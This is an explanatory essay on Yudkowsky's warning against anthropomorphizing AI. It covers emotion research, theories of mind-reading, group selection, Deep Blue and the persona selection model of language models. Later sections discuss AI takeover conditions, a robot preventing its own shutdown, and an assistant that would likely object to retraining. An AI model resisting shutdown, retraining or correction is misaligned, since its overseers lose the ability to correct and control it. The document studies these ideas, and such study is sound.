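# Yudkowsky's "Humans in Funny Suits" and the warning against anthropomorphizing AI

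## What the 2008 essay argues, and whether its premises hold

*Humans in Funny Suits* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published it on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 30 July 2008, and it is now hosted on LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. The essay is about anthropomorphism, which means assuming, without separate evidence, that something nonhuman thinks, feels or wants as a human would. Yudkowsky argues that people do this because they use their own minds as a model for predicting others. This works well when they are predicting other humans, but he expects it to mislead them about aliens and AI.

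In 2015 the essay became a chapter of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a large collection of Yudkowsky's posts. It appears in the third book, *The Machine in the Ghost*, which deals with cognition and goal-directed behaviour. The book text, hosted on the website Read the Sequences, makes the same argument but is a little shorter than the original and drops a passage about aliens who carry off women.

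The essay predates the language models behind today's AI assistants, and a later dispute about it depends on how developers make those models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During pretraining, the network receives passages from a vast body of mostly human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. During post-training, which comes later, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. Yudkowsky's essay does not consider a machine that starts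 out by imitating human writing.

### The argument

Fans of written science fiction use "humans in funny suits" as a complaint about badly imagined aliens. The phrase is close to literal on television, and Yudkowsky opens with a mock-scientific argument that evolution on a thousand planets would always produce two legs, a nose and fluent English. But he treats the body as a side issue. A creature of pure crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a human, especially like an English speaker from around the year 2000. By that standard, Yudkowsky found the Americans in *Psycho* (1960) stranger than most of the extraterrestrials he had seen on screen.

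His explanation for the mistake is an account of how people understand minds at all. He does not number the steps, but they come to this:

1. Humans share nearly all their complex mental machinery, because they belong to one sexually reproducing species.
2. Human minds were the only complex minds that our ancestors had to predict in detail.
3. So people predict a mind by making their own brain imitate it, which Yudkowsky calls empathic inference, and not by applying a theory of how brains work.
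4. Empathic inference works only as far as the predictor and the predicted are alike.
5. Aliens and AIs need not be like humans.
6. So empathic inference can fail on them, and the person using it will not notice, because one's own humanity feels like neutral background.

The essay's argument implies that how easily someone can imagine an AI's feelings is no evidence that the AI has them. It does not show that any particular AI will differ from a human.

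Much of the argument depends on the "psychological unity of humankind", the claim that people share the same mental machinery. Yudkowsky had defended it five weeks earlier in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together. Suppose it needs six, and a tenth of the population carries each one, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the genes almost never produce the benefit that would lead selection to favour them. If nine people in ten carry each gene, the chance is 0.9⁶, about 53 per cent, and the benefit is common enough for selection to act on. Since sex reshuffles the genes in every generation, complex adaptations can evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Small differences persist (some birds have smoother feathers, but they all have wings), and Yudkowsky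 allows one larger exception, for differences between the sexes. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made a similar argument in 1990 in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, which treats both the universal part of human psychology and the genetic differences between individuals as products of evolution.

Yudkowsky wrote that complex adaptations are "necessarily" universal, and his readers objected. One pointed out that a gene can spread even if it depends on another that only a fifth of the population carries, provided it does no harm on its own. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but may still be enough. Some variants also help their carriers when rare and harm them when common, so no version becomes universal, and another reader suspected that several types of personality coexist in this way. When the forum returned to the post in 2012, in *[SEQ RERUN] The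 Psychological Unity of Humankind*, one reader judged it more wrong than right. Another replied that even if the boldest claims about sex, race and culture were all true, human minds would still fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. That reply is enough for the argument about aliens, which requires only that humans resemble one another much more closely than they resemble an arbitrary mind, not that they are nearly copies.

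The claim that our ancestors had only one another to predict is also somewhat too strong, since hunters have to anticipate their prey, as a commenter noted in 2008. But Yudkowsky had already excluded animals that people merely tamed or caught in nets, and a hunted antelope shares a distant ancestor with the hunter, so their fear has the same origin. Practice at predicting antelopes is therefore poor preparation for predicting a mind that shares no ancestor with us.

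### The monster and the Marx Brothers

Early science-fiction magazine covers often showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky discusses these covers in *Mind Projection Fallacy*, another 2008 essay. A creature with its own evolutionary history has no reason to desire a human woman. Yet the artist probably never believed that all minds share human tastes, and probably never asked what the monster found attractive. Attraction depends on both the observer and the person observed, but the artist, who found the woman sexy, treated this as a fact about her alone, like her height. (Yudkowsky writes it in programming notation, as Woman.sexiness.) The artist then assumed the monster would be attracted to her too, without considering the monster's nature, and so had no occasion to doubt the assumption.

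The artist could have avoided the mistake by asking the question, but asking does not help much with humour. Yudkowsky imagines an alien that watches a Marx Brothers film with no idea why anyone would seek out such an experience. A human reader may feel sorry for it. "Don't pity them for missing out," he writes; "you've never antled." Antling is an invented word for a pleasure that humans lack. Readers have never felt its absence and cannot summon the feeling, so they cannot simulate a creature whose life revolves around it. Yudkowsky compares the urge to insist that any intelligent species must have a sense of humour, and that these aliens are just waiting for better jokes, to speaking English loudly and slowly to a foreigner, as though the words carried their meaning by themselves.

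Commenters noticed that, when inventing an alien, leaving out a human feature is easier than adding a new one. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* were supposed to have logic in place of emotion, but the writers mostly created characters who behave like humans and then complain that such behavior isn't logical.

Television aliens illustrate Yudkowsky's argument but don't provide much evidence for it, because a writer may know that a real alien would be different and still write a human in a suit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested under the original post that writers who expect to fail at real aliens could reasonably settle for "hypothetical humans" who differ in one or two respects. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*, reopened the discussion, a reader called OrphanWilde added that *Star Trek* was telling stories about humanity all along. Budget is another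 reason, since prosthetics are expensive. The evidence therefore has to come from psychology, where researchers have studied two of Yudkowsky's claims at length, one about faces and one about how people read minds.

### Do all cultures show emotion in the same way?

Yudkowsky states, without giving a source, that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. LessWrong's wiki page *Human universal* repeats the claim with the note "Citation needed to Paul Ekman". The June essay uses the claim as evidence for psychological unity. No obvious selection pressure fixes the form of a smile, so if people in every tribe smile in joy, the most likely reason is that they all inherited the same wiring.

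Ekman, an American psychologist, did believe he had shown this. In *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, a report to the US Defense Department's research agency, Ekman (1972) wrote that research in seven cultures had "conclusively settled" the question. His main method was to show people standard photographs and ask which emotion each face expressed. Ekman (1993) recalled that he and Carroll Izard, each unaware of the other's work, had found high agreement among literate peoples of East and West. Those peoples might all have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so Ekman and Wallace Friesen took the test to a preliterate society in New Guinea. Participants there heard a short story and picked the matching face from two or three photographs. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* gives the wording of the stories. In the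 one for fear, a person is alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway.

Even Ekman's claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* describes expressions as both universal and culture-specific, and attributes the differences to "display rules", the norms people learn about when and to whom they may show a feeling.

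Later researchers have gone further, questioning whether facial expressions reliably reveal emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed research on the same six emotions, covering more than 1,000 published findings according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. For a scowl to reveal anger, angry people would have to scowl fairly consistently, and scowling people would have to be angry rather than, say, concentrating. Barrett and colleagues found weak support for both. People do scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance, but their expressions vary widely with culture, situation and individual, and a scowl often expresses no emotion at all. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said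 people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry.

The review covers mostly other people's experiments. A field study shows better where the disagreement lies. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, worked with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who at the time lived in small mobile camps and ate mostly wild food. In the first of two experiments, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans produced the expected emotion word, or a synonym, 73 per cent of the time and the Hadza 24 per cent. The average hides large differences between the faces:

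| Posed face | Expected word | Hadza | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | disgust | 0% | 69% |

The scowl result seems to support Ekman, but the Hadza also used their word for anger for about a quarter of the pouts and a fifth of the gasps, so it may not have picked out scowls in particular. Gendron and colleagues do not count an action word as recognition of an emotion, so they scored it as a miss when 42 per cent of the Hadza said that the pouting person was crying and 58 per cent said that the smiling person was laughing or smiling. That rule is defensible, but somebody who looks at a pout and sees crying has surely understood something about the expression.

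The second experiment stayed close to Ekman's New Guinea method. Fifty-four Hadza and 48 Americans heard a brief story that named an emotion and chose between two photographs, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant, the Hadza chose as expected in 77 to 80 per cent of trials. On the strictest trials, where the two faces matched in both pleasantness and arousal (how worked up the person looks), the Hadza figure fell to 64 per cent, against 87 per cent for the Americans. Hadza with no schooling and little Swahili did reliably better than chance only when choosing the fearful face. Gendron and colleagues argue from this that Ekman's participants may often have only told good feelings from bad ones, which a test with two or three photographs would have recorded as recognition of a particular emotion. They add that the New Guinea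 group had long been in contact with settlers and missionaries. Their own study is also limited, because it used still photographs of Westerners in artificial poses.

Newer work has not settled the argument. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) studied people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. It found that facial movements have largely the same meaning in all three regions, though expressions in Japan were often subtler. These societies are rich and share a lot of media, so the result cannot show whether those meanings are inherited or learned. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) argues that the free-labelling studies of indigenous groups show robust agreement only about how pleasant and how aroused a face looks, but it leaves open that sensitive cameras could detect more than the human eye.

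So "the same facial expressions in every known culture" is too strong, though a shared sense of pleasant and unpleasant faces has good support. This weakens Yudkowsky's larger argument less than it seems to, because the genetic case for shared machinery never depended on faces. And if an American can misread a Hadza face, projection goes wrong even between humans, so there is little reason to trust it with other kinds of minds. The argument does have a problem if, as Gendron and colleagues think, people learn their emotion concepts from their culture. Some of what makes humans alike would then come from learning rather than descent, and a nonhuman learner might pick up some of it too. A commenter hinted at this in 2008 by asking how alien a mind that "grew up" in our culture would really be.

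### Do people read minds by simulation?

Yudkowsky's claim about empathic inference belongs to an old debate in philosophy and psychology. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and does not see somebody move it to a box. Most people over the age of four can say that she will look for it in the basket. According to the theory-theory, they predict this from mostly unspoken generalizations, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986, they don't need such generalizations. They pretend to have Sally's belief and wish, let their own decision-making run on them, and attribute the result to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) compares the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane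 will fly. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamics or test a model, and in simulation the predictor's own mind is the model.

Yudkowsky holds a very strong form of simulation theory. He argues that a brain is far too complicated for anyone to predict from general principles. Nobody can build one, or write a program that predicts people's behaviour as well as their acquaintances do. Scientists would need lifetimes to work out an equally complex system of a different kind. People can predict each other only because everyone has a similar brain and can set it to imitate someone else's anger or beliefs.

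There is evidence for simulation. It predicts that people's own states will bias their judgements of others, and people who know a fact do tend to assume that others know it too. Patients with Huntington's disease have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it on faces, although they still know what disgust is. The same patients can recognize disgust from other visual cues, which suggests that they have a second way of identifying it. The support from mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees the action performed, has weakened. Yudkowsky connected these cells with empathic inference in *Sympathetic Minds*, from January 2009. Their activity accompanies the understanding of actions, but when the encyclopedia entry was revised, researchers still disputed whether it produces that understanding, and nobody had tested whether disrupting the circuit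 in monkeys impairs it.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Mindreading* (2026) mentions the complaint that theory-theory treats people as scientists observing one another, which is not how being with other people usually feels. Simulation also has limits. Heal gives the example of predicting how a drug will affect a friend's state of mind, which requires facts about the drug that imagining oneself in the friend's place cannot supply. Many theorists now favour a mixture of the two accounts, and Yudkowsky's statement that imitation is the "only reason" people can grasp another mind at all goes beyond the evidence.

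The part of Yudkowsky's argument that matters most for AI holds up fairly well in this debate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing, because if I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, whatever I imagine comes from what I know about bridges. Heal and another simulationist, Alvin Goldman, conceded the point for bridges. They answered that simulating a radically different system does require a theory, and that simulation can work without one only between systems that are relevantly similar. These defenders of simulation theory thus stated Yudkowsky's limit on empathic inference some twenty years before he did. A later exchange is relevant to why people don't notice when such inference fails. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that a simulator must at least assume that other people are similar, which would itself be a piece of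 theory. One reply is that the similarity only has to exist, just as salt needs no theory of chemistry to dissolve in water. If that is right, simulation never involves checking for the similarity it depends on, and it will feel no different to the simulator when that similarity is missing.

Suppose people nevertheless predict other minds mainly by theory rather than by empathy. They would still go wrong about AI, because they form their generalizations about minds from dealings with humans (or inherit them, as some theory-theorists think). They could misapply a rule such as "people get angry when you insult them" to a machine as easily as they could project an imagined feeling onto it. These mistakes would be easier to correct, though, because people can revise a theory to fit new facts, whereas no effort will let a human feel what antling is like. On one version of theory-theory, children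 build their theories by testing and revising them. Yudkowsky's own example of a truly alien process is natural selection, which biologists learned to predict with mathematics and experiments once they stopped crediting it with human motives. In *Sympathetic Minds* he says that empathy is not the only possible way to predict a mind. He is thinking there of an AI that models humans as it would any other complicated object, but humans can study an AI the same way, so long as they collect evidence about that AI and do not fill gaps in the evidence by assuming it is like them.

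## The warning as a rule for reasoning about AI

Yudkowsky's warning is that nobody should attribute a humanlike trait to an AI without explaining what would have put it there. Humans get angry at insults because they inherited the machinery for anger. Anyone who expects an AI to get angry has to point to something, perhaps in its training, that would give it similar machinery or at least similar behaviour. Observed behaviour is also evidence, because if an AI reliably acts angry, something must be producing that behaviour, even if nobody yet knows what. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly advises readers to reason from how an AI is made and how it behaves.

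Somebody could follow this rule carefully and still conclude that a particular AI has a great many human traits.

### Foxes, rabbits and flour beetles

Yudkowsky thinks biology has benefited from a rule like this. In *Humans in Funny Suits* he attributes much of the field's progress since the 1960s to a "moratorium on anthropomorphizing evolution", and adds that he has been arguing for years against doing the same with AI. He had described the biological case at length in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* in November 2007.

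Foxes that breed without limit may eat all the rabbits and then starve. Before 1966, several biologists believed that predators avoid this by limiting their own breeding. The best known was the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards. John Tooby recounts in *Tooby Edge on The False Allure of Group Selection* (2023) that Wynne-Edwards argued evolution had widely produced such sacrifices to keep local groups within what their environment could support. The supposed mechanism was group selection, in which groups that limited their breeding would survive, those that didn't would die out, and the survivors would colonize the empty territory.

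The difficulty is that restrained foxes share the benefit with everyone else. The rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the cubs of foxes that did not hold back, and those cubs are more numerous. Yudkowsky gives the condition under which restraint can spread anyway:

C / B < F_ST

Restraint can spread only if C/B is less than F_ST, where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. Suppose restraint costs a fox one cub and lets its neighbours raise four more. C/B is then 0.25, so neighbours would have to be more closely related, on average, than half-siblings. Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruists and selfish individuals both persisted when altruism cost 3 per cent of an individual's fitness, purely altruistic groups did twice as well as purely selfish ones, and each group had 25 members.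 When the groups had 50 members, or the cost rose to 6 per cent, selfishness took over completely.

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment that imposed group selection artificially. He kept separate groups of flour beetles and bred preferentially from the largest groups in one treatment and the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester et al., 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection the groups averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second. Yudkowsky emphasizes that the adults in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, whereas somebody who shared Wynne-Edwards's expectations might have guessed that they were breeding less. He thinks the biologists who expected restraint began with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a mechanism to justify it.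 If they had asked what selection for small groups would favour, they would have thought of cannibalism long before voluntary restraint.

Yudkowsky leaves out half of the experiment. Cannibalism was more common in the groups that Wade selected for small size, but Goldsby and colleagues note that it was less common in those he selected for large size. In the latter, group selection had reduced a selfish behaviour. The higher rate of cannibalism in the small groups does not rule out that those beetles also laid fewer eggs.

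Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14 Group Selection in the Laboratory* describes a more striking example for defenders of group selection, William Muir's hens. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because the most productive hens were the ones that attacked their cagemates. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became peaceful and production rose 160 per cent in six generations. A pessimist who expected selection always to produce an ugly result would have been wrong about those hens. Asking what the process rewards is a better method, and it gives the right answer for both the hens and the beetles.

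The episode's support for a rule against anthropomorphism is less certain. LessWrong wiki's *Group selection* called it a "clear-cut" case of the danger, and editors removed a dissenting section that a contributor named Phil Goetz had added. The biologists were wrong about how strong group selection usually is in nature, but Yudkowsky infers their taste for harmony from the theory they chose. In 2007 a commenter suggested that the theory had a simpler origin in the fact that elephants and lions have few young at a time. Yudkowsky replied that such animals are maximizing their own surviving offspring. This answers the theory well but does not show why people believed it. Tooby, who considers the overthrow of these ideas the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin, credits logic, mathematical models and experiments. A warning about human bias may have helped, but biologists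 also needed a better theory to replace the old one.

### Resentful machines and blind ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, but they reject two popular arguments for that conclusion. One is that future AIs will resent having worked hard without pay and take revenge. Human vengefulness depends on particular neural circuitry, and a machine can be highly intelligent without it, so anyone making this argument needs a reason to think that training would build an equivalent.

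In the other argument, an AI carries on blindly with its task until the work destroys humanity, never realizing that people would have wanted something different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mistake mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical "mere machine", in this case a runaway lawnmower. But an AI able to defeat humanity would have to be very good at predicting the world, and what its operators meant by their instructions is a fact about the world. They expect such an AI to know what people want and not to care.

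Rob Bensinger had drawn that distinction in a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, arguing that an AI may understand our wishes without sharing them. Similarly, biologists know why natural selection favoured sexual desire, but they still use contraception. Understanding what people want does not guarantee good behaviour, though it may make it easier for developers to train a model to do it.

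Some stories make both mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention *The Matrix*, where the machines are disgusted by human emotion because they are supposed to be cold and logical, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Mechanomorphism also leads people to underestimate machines. In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said that a machine would always be a tool for practice and that no program would surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination.

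In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game the computer gave up a pawn with no forced way of winning it back, in return for damaging Kasparov's pawn structure and leaving his king somewhat exposed. Kasparov later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He lost that game but won the match, and lost the rematch in 1997.

Deep Blue searched through an enormous number of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a formula much cruder than a grandmaster's judgement. It had no intuition about pawns, but it searched so deeply that the long-term effects of a weak pawn structure still influenced its choice of move. It also had no passion for chess. A rising human player who suddenly lost that passion would probably play much worse, but Deep Blue's play had never depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Kasparov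 was anthropomorphizing with an extra step. He seems to have pictured a chess machine as a human player without intuition, and so expected it to play like a human but without the intuitive moves. The same assumption underlies a 1966 *Star Trek* episode in which the logical Mr Spock loses at three-dimensional chess and complains that Captain Kirk's inspired play is illogical.

Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that people think this way because the brain sorts the world into animals and objects. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognize animals by sight but still recognize objects, and others have the reverse problem. This is good evidence that the brain handles the two categories separately, but it does not show that this separation misled Kasparov.

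Kasparov's understanding of the machine was also more useful than the story suggests, and it was good enough to beat Deep Blue in 1996. In the last five games, he avoided giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, such as material to win or a king to attack, because it drifted without such a target. He thought this might have been his biggest advantage. He no longer thought himself unbeatable, but guessed that he had "a few years left" because the computer's intelligence was so inflexible. He lost the rematch a year later. His confident prediction of 1989 is the better example of mechanomorphism, and it shows that the rule has to work in both directions. Someone who claims that an AI will never do something because it lacks a human quality needs to explain why the task requires that quality.

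### Is the advice too vague?

An early commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* called the essay's warning "very weak advice". The commenter wrote that telling people to distrust their judgement when drunk is useful because they can then be more cautious when drunk and more confident when sober. But warning them not to assume that aliens are like them doesn't help them recognize when the mistake is likely, so it can only make them less certain about everything.

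In his writing on evolution, Yudkowsky observes that physicists need no training against anthropomorphizing electrons, because nothing an electron does looks like the work of a mind. The danger comes with things that look purposeful but work differently from a human, such as natural selection. People should also be more suspicious of a prediction they would like to be true, and of one they reached by imagining themselves in the AI's place.

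People can use these signs to decide when to look for an explanation of the trait, but not to decide how good the explanation must be. If a language model writes furious replies to insults, one person might say that it learned anger from human writing, and another that it learned only to produce angry text. Both have named a cause in the training, so choosing between their explanations takes further evidence about the model.

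### Is the fear of AI takeover itself anthropomorphic?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people who worry about AI takeover are anthropomorphizing, because they project a human urge to dominate onto machines. Humans evolved in groups where status brought food and mates, and a machine without that history has no reason to want power for its own sake. This is a fair use of Yudkowsky's own rule, and it counts against any story in which an AI seizes power out of ambition.

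The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it does not fear death. Deep Blue is a modest real-life example. It usually protected its queen because a player who keeps the queen is more likely to win, not because it was fond of queens.

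Deep Blue also helps to show what the argument assumes. Its search covered only chess moves, so it never tried to acquire more processors or to stop anyone from unplugging it, although both would have affected its chances of winning. An AI would have reason to take over only if it had goals about the wider world, kept pursuing them after the immediate task was done, and could make plans that included taking resources or resisting shutdown. It would also need a realistic chance of success, since otherwise cooperating with people would serve it better. Finally, it would have to have no competing aim, such as deferring to its operators, that outweighed the gain.

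None of these conditions is peculiar to humans, so Pinker and LeCun's objection does not defeat the argument. But each condition is a claim about what some future AI will be like, and the argument's defenders have to explain why training would produce such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and devote later chapters of their book to it. To support their view that an AI would probably be indifferent to humanity, they also need to argue that training is unlikely to produce one that cares about people, because the lack of a reason to expect kindness does not establish indifference.

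### Can the comparison with humans be useful anyway?

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a 2025 LessWrong post, defends the habit on practical grounds. People already know that humans are goal-directed, unpredictable, deceptive and sometimes dangerous, and that capable humans can do more harm than incapable ones. Safety researchers worry about the same properties in advanced AI, so someone who thinks of an AI agent as a kind of person may grasp the danger sooner than someone who thinks of it as software. The post predicts that early agents will make the danger clearer by pursuing their goals in strange and alarming ways. It also suggests that campaigners for AI rights could be allies, because they too would object to creating a new species carelessly.

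The post presents this view with little confidence, and it warns against taking comfort from the comparison with humans, because humans have instincts that make most of them fairly harmless to each other and an AI may have no such instincts. It suggests telling the public that developers will probably build AI that is more like humans but "missing our prosocial instincts".

One commenter doubted that the public would draw the intended lesson, because some people have already fallen in love with chatbots and more humanlike agents could make them less worried. Someone in the thread replied that some people would overlook the alarming behaviour for this reason while others would notice it, and that the overall effect is hard to predict.

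The comparison may also be unsound. Yudkowsky and Soares say they reject anthropomorphic arguments even when these favour their own side, but the post's slogan resembles the picture that misled Kasparov, a human with one part taken out. The slogan is still defensible if there are independent reasons to expect the human traits it keeps. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect some of them, such as self-preservation, in a sufficiently capable agent. In that case, the human comparison helps explain a conclusion reached by other means.

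### The same concern among language researchers

Computer scientists worried about anthropomorphism long before the AI-risk debate. Edsger Dijkstra complained in 1985 that it was so pervasive in the field that many of his colleagues did not notice the harm. Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford and Myra Cheng of Stanford made a similar complaint in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their paper, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argues that researchers rely on comparisons to humans by default and so overlook better ways to build and test language models.

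To measure the habit, they used a program that hides a technical term such as "model" in a sentence and estimates which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among 41,836 abstracts in computational linguistics, Ibrahim and Cheng found that the share with at least one such sentence rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. They also report a rise from 34 to 40 per cent in computer-science preprints between January 2023 and December 2024, but their chart of the same data runs only from 12 to 30 per cent, so the upward trend is more reliable than the percentages. The score measures wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "understands" a question may mean only that it answers correctly.

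Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words and examine five. One is that researchers should measure a model's abilities as they would a person's, for example with school exams. Such tests show where the abilities of models and humans overlap, but can miss failures that only models have. Ibrahim and Cheng instead recommend an approach from cognitive science that starts with the problem the system was trained to solve. A language model learned to predict text, so researchers should expect its accuracy to depend on how common a task or wording is in that text, and design tests to check. Other researchers have found this sensitivity even in models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1. A person who can do a calculation in its usual form can generally do an unusual version too, and people who write school exams rely on this.

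This is close to Yudkowsky's rule, since both base expectations about a system on the process that made it. But Ibrahim and Cheng are more tolerant of human comparisons. They credit such comparisons with advances, including prompting models to reason step by step, and want researchers to use other approaches alongside them. They also concede that some anthropomorphic framing may be inevitable, and even desirable, because language models learn from human-written text.

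## Are models trained on human writing humanlike?

A commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* asked how alien a mind would be if it "grew up" in our culture and was "under pressure to function well when interacting with us". Yudkowsky's essay the next day, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, does not mention the comment, but it rejects a similar idea he had often heard, that an AI raised by loving and occasionally strict parents would turn out kind.

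The title comes from a television episode that somebody described to Yudkowsky at a science-fiction convention. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry a lever off its bridge and carry it back to their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it, and Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing works on children only because natural selection gave them machinery that responds to kindness with kindness. He compares an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. Cold triggers the coat, but the animal needs genes for growing it and more genes for sensing the cold, so a flexible response takes more inherited machinery than a permanent coat. Children also do more than copy the language they hear. When they grow up among adults who speak a makeshift mixture of languages, they turn it into a creole with a proper grammar.

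An AI inherits none of this, so Yudkowsky concluded that programmers would have to deliberately build in every humanlike response. A machine that only maximizes the number of paperclips would still do so even if it were raised with great kindness.

Language models reopened the question because nobody writes their responses line by line. Pretraining fits the network to text that people wrote, so it learns to predict an angry reply after an insult, although no programmer wrote code for anger. Training has therefore built some internal machinery that produces such replies. But Yudkowsky's argument still gives a reason to doubt that it is the same machinery a human has, because what a learner takes from its surroundings depends on the learner, and a neural network learns very differently from a child.

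### Predicting people and resembling them

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were optimistic about such training in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They wrote that most people absorb their culture's values fairly well, even though parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments that suit its innate drives. Developers can adjust an AI's network directly. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," they wrote. This is in effect a reply to the lever argument, since developers would supply what evolution supplied to children. Pope and Belrose also argued that basic human values must be simple, because nearly everyone shares them and children learn them early, so a model would learn them early too.

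The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that evolution is mostly responsible for adults being sociable, as it is for their having four-chambered hearts. He also pointed out that Pope and Belrose's evidence comes from language models and would not carry over to an AI built in a very different way. But he agreed that pretraining has no close human equivalent, because people imitate each other when they want to, whereas a pretrained model produces the text it predicts and needs no desire to imitate.

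Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), seven months before Pope and Belrose's essay, that even "imitate" is the wrong word, because text can be much harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The person who made the list only had to multiply two primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorize 8,633 to predict the factors. Likewise, scientists report the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to predict it. Since the training task is different from being a human, and harder, Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if the network solved it by thinking as humans do.

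The argument holds for perfect prediction, which no network achieves. If the product is long enough, a real model will predict its factors badly. But much of what people write does depend on their beliefs, moods and wishes, so a network that keeps track of these will predict better. It might do this without sharing them, as a novelist keeps track of a murderer's motives. In that case, whether a language model is humanlike depends on whether one means the network itself or the character it is writing.

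### The network and the character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a theory on this distinction in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the underlying idea to earlier writers and describe how it applies to today's assistants.

During pretraining, the network learns to simulate characters, or personas. In one example, a model that had only been pretrained was given the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model had to represent what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. From its huge body of training text, the network learns many such characters, including real people, fictional people and robots.

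A developer can already turn this network into a crude assistant by giving it a transcript in which a user talks to a helpful "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's next line. An early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The user is then talking to a character in a document that the network is continuing.

The transcript leaves open what sort of character the Assistant is, and post-training narrows this down. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence. If the example contains a certain response, characters who would have given that response become more likely, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

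new odds of A against B = old odds × P(response | A) / P(response | B)

Here A and B are two possible characters for the Assistant. The network ends up with a range of likely characters, and the conversation so far influences which one a user meets.

On this theory, anthropomorphic reasoning about the character is useful for two reasons. The network must represent the character's preferences and beliefs to generate its responses, so someone who knows them can predict what the character will do in new situations. An assistant that objects to harmful requests will probably also object to retraining that would make it comply. Human psychology also helps developers foresee what the character will learn. A child praised for bullying may become a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential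 should train it to say that it can't reveal them, because training it to say that it doesn't know them gives the network evidence that the character lies.

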